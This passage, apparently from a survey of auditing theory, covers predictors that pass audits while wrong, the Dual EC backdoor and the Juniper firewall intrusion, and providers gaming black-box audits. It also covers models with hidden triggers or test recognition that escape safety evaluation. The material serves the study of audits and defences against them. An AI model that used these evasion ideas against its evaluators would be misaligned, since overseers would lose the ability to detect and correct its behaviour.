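Because the test's advantage is a group's average error multiplied by its share of the files, a predictor can be badly wrong about a small group and still pass. Suppose patients with a rare tumour make up 2% of the files, survive at a rate of 0.8 and receive an average prediction of 0.3. The advantage is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the predictor still passes at a tolerance of ε = 0.01. To keep the error below 0.05 in every group of that size, the auditor has to lower ε to 0.001.

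Multi-accuracy also allows a predictor to treat similar people very differently. Suppose every patient has an even chance of survival, and a program randomly predicts 0 or 1 for each. The average prediction is close to 0.5 in any sizeable group that is simple to describe, so the program passes a board with no access to the predictions. A board that sees the predictions can check whether they match the outcomes. Outcomes generated from the predictions always match, while real ones match half the time, which gives the board an advantage of 0.5.

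Multicalibration rules this program out by requiring that, among the members of each group who receive a prediction of v, a share of about v survive. Dwork and colleagues prove that a predictor that passes a suitable class of sample-access tests is multicalibrated, and that multicalibration for a suitable collection of groups is enough to pass such tests, with some loss in the tolerance. Tests that need little computation correspond to groups whose membership takes little computation to determine. The definition does not cover prediction values that are very rare within a group, because an auditor could not estimate their survival rates from a small sample.

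### Building a predictor that passes

The construction uses the audit as a training procedure. It starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone and then repeats these steps:

1. Run every test A in the class on real outcomes and on outcomes generated from the current predictions. Record the difference Δ between the rates at which it outputs 1, keeping the sign.
2. If no difference is larger than ε in size, stop and release the predictor.
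3. Otherwise, pick a test that succeeded and compute δ(i) = A(i, 1) − A(i, 0) for each patient. This is 1 if the test outputs 1 only for survival, −1 if it does so only for death, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference.
4. Change each prediction from p(i) to p(i) + ½Δδ(i), cut it off at 0 and 1, and return to step 1.

Suppose that half of 1,000 loan applicants repay with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, and, for now, that their files show who belongs to the reliable half. A test that outputs 1 for reliable applicants who repay will output 1 in 40% of real cases and 25% of generated ones, so Δ = 0.15. The update raises the prediction for the reliable half from 0.5 to 0.575. Each further update on this test shrinks the gap between the prediction and 0.8 by a quarter. After ten updates in total, the prediction is about 0.78 and Δ is below 0.01. A similar test lowers the prediction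 for the other half to about 0.22.

The procedure stops because every update lowers the prediction error by a minimum amount, and the error is limited from the start. The error is the average of (r(i) − p(i))². Since Δ equals the average of (r(i) − p(i))δ(i), a successful test identifies a direction in which the predictions are wrong, even though nobody knows r. The update then lowers the error by at least Δ² − ¼Δ², which is more than ¾ε², and cutting off the predictions at 0 and 1 never increases the error. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an error of at most ¼, so there can be at most 1/(3ε²) updates, or 3,333 for ε = 0.01, however complicated the true probabilities are.

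The same argument covers tests that query the predictor or read its code, because each round runs them on the current version. It also shows that the procedure moves the predictions towards the truth only while some test in the class can still detect a fault in them, and stops when none can.

Each round can take a lot of computation. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, but trying the tests one by one takes time proportional to their number. For general classes, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that finding a successful test requires agnostic learning, the hard problem of finding the best-fitting rule when no rule fits perfectly. A developer can realistically run the procedure against a list of a few thousand tests. A predictor that passes every possible test of a million logic gates also provably exists, but the procedure gives no practical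 way to find it. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that for any finite list, even a predictor that uses no randomness can satisfy all the tests at a nearly optimal rate.

### The predictor outgrows its auditor

Each update builds two copies of the successful test into the predictor. If no test has more than s gates, the predictor grows by a few times s per round and has O(s/ε²) gates after O(1/ε²) rounds. This bound holds for auditors with no access or sample access to the predictor. For auditors of one million gates and a tolerance of 0.01, it gives 1,000,000/0.0001, or ten billion gates, ignoring constants. The bound does not depend on the true probabilities, so a predictor of about that size could pass even if survival depended on a process far too complex for any computer to simulate.

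Like a Nisan–Wigderson generator, the construction allows the generator to be larger than its auditor, in this case ten thousand times larger. Rothblum notes in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning* that in cryptography the auditor is usually larger than the generator.

Later work showed that a predictor does not always need to be larger than the tests it passes. In *Supersimulators*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) review three earlier arguments that it must be. One fixes a size and then picks a true function that is almost uncorrelated with every predictor of that size. A somewhat larger test that computes the function itself can then distinguish it from all those predictors. Dwork and Tankala avoid this obstacle by fixing the true function first and choosing the size afterwards. In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (2025), they prove that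 every yes-or-no function then has a "supersimulator", a predictor that passes tests far larger than itself.

The reason is again that accuracy can improve by a large amount only so many times. The argument uses a sequence of sizes, each the hundredth power of the one before. If the predictor at one size fails a test at the next size up, an update turns it into a larger and more accurate predictor. This can't continue indefinitely, so at some size the predictor passes every test up to the hundredth power of its own size. For a tolerance of 0.1, this is guaranteed to happen at some size below n^(10³⁰⁰), where n is the length of a file in bits. No one could build a circuit near that size, so the theorem has little direct bearing on real audits. It does refute the idea that an auditor with much more computation than the predictor can always find a test the predictor fails.

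### An incorrect model that passes

Dwork and colleagues interpret their result in two ways. An honest developer can learn a model of survival that withstands very powerful scrutiny, even by auditors who have its full description. But passing does not require p to be close to r, so a developer can equally well learn an incorrect model whose errors no efficient inspection can detect.

The loan applicants illustrate this if we now suppose that membership of the reliable half depends on the file in a way that no efficient program can compute, even after studying many examples. The 1,000 applicants must come from a much larger population, since otherwise a test could contain a list of the 500 reliable ones. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone now passes at all four levels. In any sizeable group that an auditor can pick out, the two halves are about equally common, so about half the members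 repay, as predicted. Queries always return 0.5, and reading the code reveals nothing more.

An auditor with unlimited computation would catch the error. It could output 1 whenever a reliable applicant repays or an unreliable one defaults. This happens in 80% of real cases and 50% of generated ones, which gives an advantage of 0.3.

The error is costly, though nobody with limited computation can avoid the cost. Suppose a lender gains $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default. At a predicted repayment rate of 0.5, it expects to lose $500 per loan, so it rejects all 1,000 applicants. If it knew the true rates, it would lend to the 500 reliable applicants and expect to earn $400 on each, or $200,000 in total.

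A lender with no better information can rely on a predictor that passes the audit, as long as the rival rules for choosing applicants are also limited to the auditor's class. If outcomes really followed the predictions, acting on the predictions would cost the lender no more on average than following any rival rule. A test can calculate, for each case, the difference in cost between acting on the predictions and following a given rival rule. If the predictor passes that test, the average difference must be almost the same on real outcomes, so the rival rule cannot do much better there either. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) studies tests of this form and shows that passing them is equivalent in power to multi-accuracy combined with overall calibration.

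### When the developer has another aim

A developer with more computing power than the auditor, or with a secret key, may be able to compute who is reliable when the auditor cannot. It also chooses its predictor after the auditor has set the tests. Many different predictors pass, so the developer can search among them for the one that best serves some aim of its own.

If the auditor has no access, the developer can even swap the two halves, assigning 0.2 to reliable applicants and 0.8 to unreliable ones. The auditor cannot compute which applicants belong to which half, so both the generated and the real outcomes look like coin tosses. A lender that followed these predictions would lend to the 500 unreliable applicants and lose about $700,000. It would soon notice by comparing the predictions with what happened, which amounts to a sample-access test. The outcome that the predictor rates as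 more likely occurs in only 20% of real cases but in 80% of generated ones, so the test has an advantage of 0.6.

Sample access prevents the swap but still leaves the developer some freedom. Suppose half of each kind of applicant live in the north and half in the south, and the developer wants to keep loans out of the south. The developer can predict 0.8 and 0.2 correctly in the north and assign 0.5 to everyone in the south. The predictions are calibrated in both regions, and in every group the auditor can compute, so the predictor passes. The lender breaks even at a repayment rate of two thirds, so it makes 250 loans in the north and none in the south, where 250 applicants are just as reliable.

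The training procedure described earlier would never produce this predictor. It starts at 0.5 for everyone and changes a prediction only when a test succeeds. Here no test succeeds, so it would leave both north and south at 0.5. The auditor's class of tests is the same in both cases, and the same predictors pass, but the developer chooses among them differently.

The ordinary procedure may leave small errors anywhere, but a developer who wanted to harm one small group could also concentrate all the error the tolerance allows on that group. With ε = 0.01, the developer could lower the predictions for 20 of the 1,000 applicants by 0.5, provided that the rest were accurate. A tighter tolerance would limit this harm, but it requires more data, and an honest developer may need a much larger predictor. Lowering ε to 0.001 raises the bound on the predictor's size from ten billion gates to a trillion.

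*Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) makes passing tests the explicit goal. Its algorithm issues a probability distribution before each outcome arrives, and passes a specified class of tests in the long run even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Farina and Perdomo explain that the method aims to make predictions that will do well on the tests in hindsight, rather than to mimic Nature, and that it does not guarantee statistical closeness to the truth.

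One example is predicting the next token in a text, as language models do. The tests are linear functions of some fixed numerical representation of the text so far. After T tokens, the average gap between real and predicted tokens on such a test is at most 4‖h‖√(G/T), where ‖h‖ measures the size of the test and G is the largest squared length of a representation. If both are 1, the gap is at most 0.01 after 160,000 tokens. This bound holds however the text was produced, so passing the tests is little evidence that the model has captured the process that produced it. In another example, the algorithm passes tests on the output of a physical system without recovering the equations that govern it.

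### Using the predictor to check itself

An auditor with query access can catch the developer who wanted to keep loans out of the south. For each southern applicant, the auditor submits the same file with a northern address. If reliability does not depend on the address, the predictor's answer of 0.8 or 0.2 shows whether the applicant is in the reliable half, which the auditor still cannot compute on its own. The auditor then outputs 1 if the applicant is southern and the outcome is the one this answer makes more likely. That happens in 40% of real cases and 25% of generated ones, so the advantage is 0.15.

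Dwork and colleagues use the same idea to prove a lower bound on the computation a predictor needs to pass. They divide the population into blocks and let the outcomes in each block follow a yes-or-no function, with the functions f₁, f₂, f₃, ... becoming harder and harder to compute. One test computes f₁ and checks the outcomes in block 1. To pass it, a predictor must get f₁ right on nearly all of that block. The test for block 2 runs too briefly to compute f₂ directly, but it can work out f₂ from several values of f₁, which it gets by querying the predictor about block 1. A predictor that passes this test must also be right about block 2, and the next test uses its answers there to check f₃. The tests continue to need little computation, while the predictor has to compute harder and harder functions.

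The functions come from counting cliques. A k-clique is a set of k points in a network that are all linked to one another. A test can count the k-cliques in a network of n points with n queries, each for the number of (k − 1)-cliques among one point's neighbours. For example, in a network of four points with all six possible links, each point has three neighbours, with three links among them. The four counts add up to 12, which includes each triangle three times, so there are four triangles.

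The proof handles two complications. First, the predictor only has to be right on most inputs, so a test might query it on inputs where it is wrong. The test therefore converts each query into queries about randomly chosen networks, repeats this several times and takes the majority answer. Second, a clique count can be a large number but outcomes are yes or no, so each outcome encodes a single bit derived from the count.

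Suppose that counting k-cliques takes at least n^(αk) steps for some constant α above zero. Then for some outcomes there are tests that each take about n³ steps and n queries, but that no predictor can pass at a tolerance of 1/(100k) in far fewer than n^(αk) steps. For example, if α is ½, n is 1,000 and k is 20, each test takes about a billion steps, while a predictor that passes takes about 10³⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. Even an auditor with a limited budget can therefore force a developer to do far more computation than the audit requires, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument from reversed roles.

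The predictor also becomes much larger at this level. In each round, the construction has to replace every query in the successful test with a full copy of the current predictor, so with q queries per test, the predictor's size grows by a factor of about 2q + 1 per round. For tests of a million gates and ten queries, the bound after ten rounds is about 5 × 10¹⁹ gates, compared with about 30 million for sample access.

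| Access level | What the auditor sees besides the file and the outcome | Size that is enough to pass |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | O(s/ε²) |
| Sample | The prediction for that case | O(s/ε²) |
| Query | Predictions for q cases of its choice | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code | The whole program | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

Here, s is the size of the largest test and d is the number of bits in a file. The last row covers tests whose size is polynomial in d and in the length of the program. None of the bounds depends on how complex the true probabilities are, so a developer with enough computation can pass at every level.

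The assumption about cliques has lost some of its support, because theorists used to derive it from the exponential time hypothesis, which has now been refuted. The refutation does not by itself provide a fast way to count cliques, so the assumption may still be true. Dwork and colleagues also prove a version that needs only the milder assumption that BPP ≠ PSPACE, which means that efficient randomised algorithms cannot solve every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In this version, no polynomial-time predictor passes a certain class of polynomial-time tests, but the tolerance has to be much smaller, and the cases come from a distribution that may take exponential time to sample.

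### What auditors should be allowed to ask

Dwork and colleagues draw a political conclusion from the lower bound. They argue that auditors of risk scores, which courts in the United States often use, should have at least query access, because historical predictions alone are not enough. With the same computing budget, an auditor who can query the predictor can run significantly stronger tests.

The timing of the questions also matters. Suppose an auditor may query the predictor only before seeing the cases, and keeps a summary of the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that these queries add nothing to sample access if the predictor already passes every sample-access test of the same size, because those tests include one for each possible summary, with the summary built in. The extra power comes from questions about the case at hand, such as what the predictor would output if a southern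 applicant's file had a northern address. If the right to query expires before the auditor receives the cases and their outcomes, it may therefore provide little more than a list of past predictions would.

The lower bound doesn't establish how much query access would help in practice, because it applies to outcomes that the researchers designed so that answers to easier cases help check harder ones. Nobody has shown that survival or loan repayment has this structure. Queries are also useless against the predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone, because its answers contain no information. The developer who disfavours the south could switch to that predictor, which would at least treat both regions alike. The developer could also try to recognise altered files and answer 0.5 only to those.

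The definition assumes that the auditor queries the same fixed predictor that people will use, but a provider who wants to pass the audit may violate this assumption. Both lower bounds are for auditors with query access, so they do not establish how much more an auditor would gain from reading the code. The theory also does not cover auditors who can demand an explanation and check it, as weak verifiers do with strong provers.

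Better data about the people in the files can help an auditor even when more access to the predictor does not. If bank statements showed which applicants were reliable, an auditor who had them could immediately reject the predictor that assigns 0.5 to everyone, even without seeing its predictions. Dwork and colleagues note that a person may easily obtain such information even when no efficient program could compute it from the old file. The developer can add the new data and resume training from the current predictor. Each significant improvement reduces the same squared error, so the number of such improvements is limited. Rothblum warns that a file may contain enough information about most people but lack what matters for a protected group. More computation would not help an auditor who has only those files, but collecting the missing information might.

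## Dual EC, a random number generator with a suspect designer

The developer who kept loans out of the south relied on being able to compute something the auditor could not. Someone who designs a random number generator can get a similar advantage from a single secret number. The usual picture, in which the defender builds the generator, leaves out this possibility. It became a practical concern with Dual EC, a generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommended from 2006 to 2013. The National Security Agency (NSA), whose work includes breaking codes, supplied the design.

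Cryptographers had a theory of hostile designers ten years before the standard. *The Dark Side of “Black-Box” Cryptography* (Young and Yung, 1996) introduced kleptography, in which a manufacturer alters a device so that its output leaks the customer's secrets to the manufacturer alone. To everyone else, the output can be indistinguishable from that of an unaltered device.

### How a constant can hide a key

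Dual EC keeps a secret number s. The standard fixes two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. Adding s copies of P gives the point sP, and adding s copies of Q gives sQ. In each round, the generator takes the x-coordinate of sQ, drops 16 of its 256 bits and outputs the rest. It then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

On this curve there is always a number d for which P = dQ. Someone who knows d can multiply the output point by it and get d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. The x-coordinate of sP is the next secret number, which determines all later output. The missing 16 bits leave only 65,536 possibilities to try. Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, tested this by replacing Q with a point of their own. In every experiment, 32 bytes of output were enough to identify the secret number.

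The same trick works with powers of whole numbers if we keep only remainders after division by 23. Let Q = 5 and d = 3, so P is the remainder of 5³, which is 10. If the secret number is 7, the output is the remainder of 5⁷, which is 17, and the next secret number is the remainder of 10⁷, which is 14. Someone who sees 17 and knows d can compute the remainder of 17³, which is also 14, and predict that the next output will be 13.

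In the toy version, anyone can find d by trying all 22 exponents. On the real curve there are about 2²⁵⁶ candidates, and a feasible way to find d would break elliptic-curve cryptography in general. Someone who already has d needs very little computation to predict the generator's output. In *Dual EC*, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) summarise experiments in which researchers put their own constants into widely used software, so that they knew d. A cluster with 16 processors broke an encrypted web connection in about 2.4 seconds for one library and about an hour for another.

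In 2015, Dodis, Ganesh and colleagues formally defined this kind of backdoor in *A Formal Treatment of Backdoored Pseudorandom Generators*. A setup program randomly generates a public key (P and Q in Dual EC) and a secret key (d). Any test that runs for at most t steps and is given only the public key must have an advantage of at most δ, while the designer's program, which is also given the secret key, must have an advantage of at least ε. The keys must be random because, for any fixed P and Q, there is an efficient program that has the right d written into it and can predict the output.

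Dodis and colleagues proved that generators with such a back door exist if and only if there is public-key encryption whose ciphertexts look random. With that encryption, a generator can output an encrypted copy of its next state, which only the designer can decrypt. Conversely, anyone with a back-doored generator's public key can send the designer a secret bit by sending the generator's output for 1 and truly random bits for 0. This equivalence may explain why nobody has reported such a back door in a generator built only from hash functions or block ciphers, like the other three in NIST's standard.

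An auditor with unlimited computing power could work out d but still not know whether Dual EC's designer had it. An honest designer can pick Q at random and never learn d, while a dishonest one can pick d at random and compute Q from it. Both methods produce every possible Q equally often, so the statistical distance between the two distributions of Q is zero. The auditor therefore needs evidence of how the designer chose Q.

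### From draft standard to Juniper's firewalls

The international standards body ISO adopted Dual EC in 2005, before NIST did. According to Bernstein and colleagues, the US delegation to ISO had objected to an entire draft on random numbers in 2003 and attached a 153-page replacement that included Dual EC with the same P and Q.

In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, where Q came from. Johnson answered that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that one could also generate Q by a standard method, but that the NSA had rejected this and did not allow him to discuss it publicly. By January 2005 two cryptographers at Certicom had found the back door and applied for a patent on ways to use or prevent it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft reported the same attack to a US standards committee that year.

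In March and May 2006, outside researchers also showed that the output bits were biased. Dodis and colleagues put the advantage in distinguishing them from random bits at about 1/100, for a test that takes about 2¹⁶ steps and needs no secret key. The most obvious fix, outputting far fewer bits per round, would also have closed the back door. NIST published the standard in June 2006 without correcting the bias.

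Ferguson and Dan Shumow made their warning public at a conference in August 2007. They stated in their slides that they were not accusing NIST of planting anything, and said only that security depended on nobody knowing d. NIST kept the algorithm, writing that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers or ever would. Dozens of commercial libraries offered Dual EC, and RSA Security's BSAFE library used it by default, though most cryptographers at the time considered it dead.

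On 5 September 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported on leaked NSA documents about a programme to weaken commercial encryption. NIST advised against using Dual EC that month. In April 2014 it removed the algorithm from its draft, citing its own evaluation and a lack of public confidence (NIST, 2014). It published the final revision in June 2015.

That December, Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018) reconstructed the history from old versions of the software. In 2008 Juniper had added Dual EC with its own Q. It meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the numbers an attacker needs, but a programming error kept the second generator from running in the default configuration.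 The same release increased the length of certain random values, which the device sends openly, from 20 bytes to 32. The attack needs at least about 26 bytes of a single point's x-coordinate, and the longer values reveal 30.

Around 2012 an intruder replaced Juniper's Q with another point and changed the expected answer in the built-in self-test to match. Juniper's official releases carried the intruder's Q for about three years. As Checkoway and colleagues point out, the new output was cryptographically indistinguishable from the old, so no measurement of the output could have revealed the change. Juniper found the change by reviewing the code. To confirm that the attack worked, the researchers put their own Q into a device they had bought and decrypted its connections.

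### What is known about intent

This proves that whoever chose the constants could have kept a working key, but nobody has publicly produced the d that belongs to NIST's constants. The experiments with web connections, posted in April 2014, demonstrated the attack in practice using constants the researchers had generated themselves. A month later Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, wrongly said that no critic had yet done this.

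The evidence of intent is circumstantial but strong. The *New York Times* wrote that classified memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters reported that the NSA paid RSA Security $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in BSAFE. George says the NSA wanted the algorithm for itself and expected nobody else to choose anything so ugly and slow, which is hard to reconcile with that payment. NIST says it initially dealt with the weakness by giving users a way to generate other constants. But Bernstein and colleagues point out that the standard advised against doing so and that products with other constants could not be certified.

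The Juniper case is less clear. The 2012 change was plainly hostile, since somebody broke in to make it, but nothing public shows whether anyone knew the d for Juniper's original Q. According to a news article reposted on the BreachExchange mailing list, Juniper blamed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" in 2020. The article also says that the NSA told a senator's staff about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the report.

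### Remedies that do not rely on testing

Statistical tests, self-tests and certification check what a generator does. They revealed the bias in Dual EC but could not reveal the back door, and the laboratory that certified ScreenOS did not notice that the second generator never ran. The more useful remedies restrict how people make the generator, or change its output so that a back door no longer helps an attacker.

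One defense is to derive constants by a public procedure. A standards body can hash a published phrase and use the result as the x-coordinate of Q. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and the designer has no feasible way to learn d. This is much like the idea that Johnson was not allowed to discuss. A public procedure protects less well against a designer who secretly knows that certain curves are weak, because the designer can try many phrases until one produces a weak curve. *How to manipulate curve standards* (Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, 2014) found that the computation needed for such sabotage depends on the public's criteria for accepting a curve. If one curve in a million were weak and the public accepted any phrase, the designer would need about a million tries.

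Users can also add randomness that the designer could not foresee. Dual EC accepted such additional input, and in the 2006 version this often defeated the back door. In March 2007 NIST added a step that made the back door work again. The official reason was to protect earlier output if someone stole the generator's state, though Bernstein and colleagues describe a simpler way to do that. The attacker still had to guess any later input, but this was not always difficult. In one library the input consisted of the time, a counter and a process number, and an attacker who knew the last two needed at most a million guesses.

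Dodis and colleagues showed that hashing the output doesn't stop a backdoor if the designer knows the hash function in advance. The generator can encrypt its state for the designer and leak the ciphertext one bit per output. For each bit, it draws candidate outputs until the first bit of the hash matches the next bit of the ciphertext. This takes about two tries per bit, and the output still looks random. After 1,000 outputs, the designer can decrypt a 1,000-bit ciphertext and predict the later outputs.

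The remedy is a salt, a random value that users add to the hash's input after the design is final. It works even if the designer later learns the salt. The proof treats the hash as a random function. Output that looks random to outsiders can rarely repeat, so even the holder of the secret key has little chance of guessing a complete output. For a 256-bit output, that chance is at most about 2⁻¹²⁸ if δ is negligible. The hashed value doesn't help the key holder without an exact guess.

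Having several independent implementers guards against sabotage by one of them, but it would not guard against sabotaged constants in the standard. RSA Security, Microsoft and OpenSSL all wrote their own code, and all used the same Q. Combining different generators gives more protection. If one of two generators is secure and their seeds are independent, adding their outputs bit by bit gives a stream that nobody can feasibly predict. *Immunizing Backdoored PRGs* (Ball, Dodis and Goldin, 2023) studies the harder case in which all the generators have back doors.

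Open review found the weakness more than once and before publication, but the response failed. The people who knew about it told a committee or a patent office, and the body that could have replaced Q deferred to the agency that had supplied it.

### The five role questions

| Role question | Dual EC as NIST published it | ScreenOS after the 2012 change |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the generator? | The NSA | Juniper, except for the intruder's constant |
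| Who gains if it passes? | Users, and whoever knows d | The intruder |
| Who has more computation? | It makes little difference | It makes little difference |
| Who moves last? | Users, if they add fresh randomness | The intruder |
| Who holds a secret? | Users (the seed), and the NSA if it kept d | Users (the seed), and presumably the intruder (the new d) |

So even in cryptography, the defender does not always design the generator. The hostile party here needed a secret, a reason to use it and a say in the design, but not more computing power than anyone else. An AI developer can have all three even if its model is no stronger than the auditor.

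### What carries over to trained models

Developers choose a model's training data, reward and starting point, and can plant hidden behaviour through them, even though nobody picks the weights by hand as someone picked Q. The closest equivalent to a public procedure for generating constants is a published training recipe that an outsider could rerun to compare the weights. But repeating a large training run costs about as much as the original and may not reproduce the weights exactly, whereas repeating a hash takes a fraction of a second. Developers also have far more choices in designing a recipe than in picking a phrase to hash. Even an exact match would show only that the weights came from the stated data, which might itself be the problem.

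Salting does not transfer well to AI models, because hashing a model's answer makes it worthless. Random bits remain useful after hashing because the user only needs them to be unpredictable. An auditor could still reword queries at random, or train the model further on data chosen after delivery. The proof for salted generators does not cover either method, so only an experiment or a different proof could show whether they disable a planted behaviour.

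Comparing models from independent developers may help, though models trained on the same data can share a fault, as the three libraries shared Q. Open review is harder for a model than it was for Dual EC, because Dual EC's description is short enough that one unexplained constant stood out, while a model has billions of weights and all of them are unexplained. Reviewers will probably learn more from the training data and the records of how the developer used it than from the weights.

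The protection against a later swap works almost the same way for AI models. An auditor can publish a hash of the weights it tested, and anyone who downloads the model can check that the file is the same. They should get the hash from the auditor rather than from the file's supplier, since the intruder at Juniper changed the expected test answer along with the constant. People who use a model on the provider's servers never see the file, so they cannot make this check.

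## Black-box audits of a provider that wants to pass

When a model runs only on its provider's servers, an outside auditor usually has to send queries and judge the model by the answers. Query access made it much harder for the risk predictors above to pass, but only if the auditor queries the same predictor that people use. A provider that wants to pass can give the auditor different answers from those it gives its users. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* that regulators currently have to announce audits in advance. This gives the provider time to prepare.

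A case from Japan shows how this can work even without a model. Regulators there were searching Meta's public Ad Library for fraudulent advertisements. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent advertisements it found. The regulators' searches then showed no fraudulent advertisements, although Meta had not introduced systematic filtering.

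Most research on such manipulation deals with fairness audits, where a common measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable answers. Suppose a regulator allows a gap of 0.10 and sends 400 queries, half from each group, to a lender whose gap is 0.11. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the lender can pass by changing two answers. If the smaller group had only 40 members in the audit, changing one of their answers would be enough. In a safety audit, the provider could send the auditor's queries to a more cautious model.

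### Dropping the assumption of truthful answers

*Fade to grey* (2026) argues that most audit methods assume truthful answers and that this assumption is no longer realistic. Le Merrer and Tredan compare providers to the carmaker in the "Dieselgate" scandal, whose cars reduced their emissions when they detected that they were being measured. They want auditors to use methods that estimate bias despite manipulation and try to detect the manipulation.

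Such methods need some knowledge of the model beyond its answers, such as its type or its training data. According to Le Merrer and Tredan, each added assumption makes the audit more efficient but limits it to fewer models, and makes it rely on one more statement that the provider could falsify. They therefore recommend assuming as little as possible and checking each assumption by outside means, such as legal powers to inspect data on the provider's servers.

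### Models that change after the audit

A provider can also answer truthfully during the audit and replace the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case. The provider first declares a class H of models it might use, such as decision trees of a certain depth. The auditor then queries the current model h on a set of inputs S. The new model must come from H, and it must give the same answers as h on S because the auditor could repeat those queries.

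Let μ(h) be the parity gap of model h over the whole population, and let H(h, S) be the set of models in H that agree with h on S. The μ-diameter is the largest difference in the gap between any two of these models:

diam(H(h, S)) = max |μ(h′) − μ(h″)|, over all h′ and h″ in H(h, S)

An audit is manipulation-proof if its estimate of the gap is accurate and the diameter is below a chosen tolerance. Since the gap can range from −1 to 1, the diameter is at most 2.

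The main theorem covers the class of all yes-or-no functions. This class has diameter 2 − (s₁ + s₀), where s₁ and s₀ are the fractions of each group that the auditor has queried. For example, suppose a population of 1,000 is split into two equal groups and the auditor queries 50 people from each. The provider must keep those 100 answers, but it can approve the other 450 people in one group and reject the other 450 in the second, or do the reverse. The gap in the groups' approval rates differs by 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 between these two models.

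The formula depends only on how many people the auditor queries from each group, so no way of choosing them can do better than random sampling with the same numbers. To bring the diameter below 0.1, the auditor would have to query more than 95% of each group. Unlimited computing power would not help, because the auditor cannot deduce the missing answers from the ones it has.

Real models cannot represent every function, but Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to model classes that can fit any answers on a limited number of inputs while following a chosen rule elsewhere with few errors. In the example, if the new model deviates from the provider's plan for 5% of the unaudited people, the diameter is still at least 1.62.

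They tested four types of model, from linear models to gradient-boosted trees, on three datasets covering exam results, reoffending and income. They tried 500 combinations of settings and audited a random tenth of each dataset. They also measured each model class's capacity, which is how well it can fit random labels. Classes with more capacity had larger diameters on all three datasets. Some diameters came close to the maximum on exam results and income, but the effect was smaller on reoffending, where no class had much capacity.

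The settings that gave the best predictions mostly had low capacity and a diameter near zero, so a provider that cared only about accuracy would usually be easy to audit. But switching to the most manipulable settings lowered accuracy by less than 1% in ten of the twelve combinations of dataset and model type. A regulator could ask why a provider declared a class with far more capacity than its task required. The experiments did not include large language models, and this question would be less useful for them because they all have enormous capacity.

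### Behaviour that is rare in tests and common in use

A provider does not need to replace a model that misbehaves only on inputs the tests rarely include. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calls such inputs triggers and compares two models, one safe and one unsafe, that give identical answers to everything else. The bounds use these symbols:

- m is the number of test queries.
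- ε is the probability that a random test query is a trigger.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use is a trigger.
- ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the unsafe model's average losses on ordinary inputs and on triggers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The safe model's average loss is ℓ₀ throughout.
- L = |ℓ₁ − ℓ₀| is the loss gap.
- R is the average loss in real use, which is δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀ for the unsafe model, and R̂ is the auditor's estimate of R.

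If the auditor draws its queries at random from the test distribution, then for at least one of the two models the expected error satisfies

E|R̂ − R| ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Suppose one test query in 10,000 is a trigger, the auditor sends 1,000 queries, half of all inputs in real use are triggers, and the loss gap is 1. The bound is then (0.5/4) × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.11.

The reasoning behind the bound supports a bound twice as large. With probability about 90.5%, the auditor sees no triggers and gets the same answers from both models. The true losses are 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one, so any single estimate is off by at least 0.25 on average over the two. Multiplying by 0.905 gives an expected error of at least about 0.23.

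The auditor needs ln(20)/ε queries, about 30,000, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one trigger. Five queries drawn from real use would be enough.

One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose tests include little snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region. A model that recognises tests is an extreme case, with ε near 0 and δ near 1. In every case the auditor has too few relevant samples, and more computing power would not provide them.

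An auditor may also choose its own queries, for example by testing the car in snow. Srivastava proves a bound for this case too, but it is much weaker:

E|R̂ − R| ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers this gives 0.0000225, about 5,000 times less than before. The proof places the triggers with a random hash function, so every input has the same small chance ε of being a trigger. On average, triggers are therefore as rare in real use as in tests. The theorem does not show that an auditor who chooses its queries well will miss a trigger that is common in use.

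### When a secret protects the trigger

Srivastava uses cryptography to make triggers common in use but practically impossible for the auditor to find. The construction relies on a trapdoor one-way function f, which is a one-way function that someone with a secret key can easily invert. Each input to the model is a pair (x, π) of n-bit strings, and the unsafe model misbehaves when f(π) = x. A random test pair meets this condition with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In use, someone with the key computes the right π for each x, so every input is a trigger.

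According to the theorem, no polynomial-time auditor without the key can tell the two models apart noticeably better than chance. This assumes that the auditor also cannot compute f. Otherwise the auditor could set off the trigger by picking any π, computing f(π) and submitting the pair. The proof also requires f to be hard to guess, and being hard to invert does not guarantee this. For example, the RSA function maps 1 to 1 under every key, so an auditor could set off an RSA version of the trigger with the pair (1, 1).

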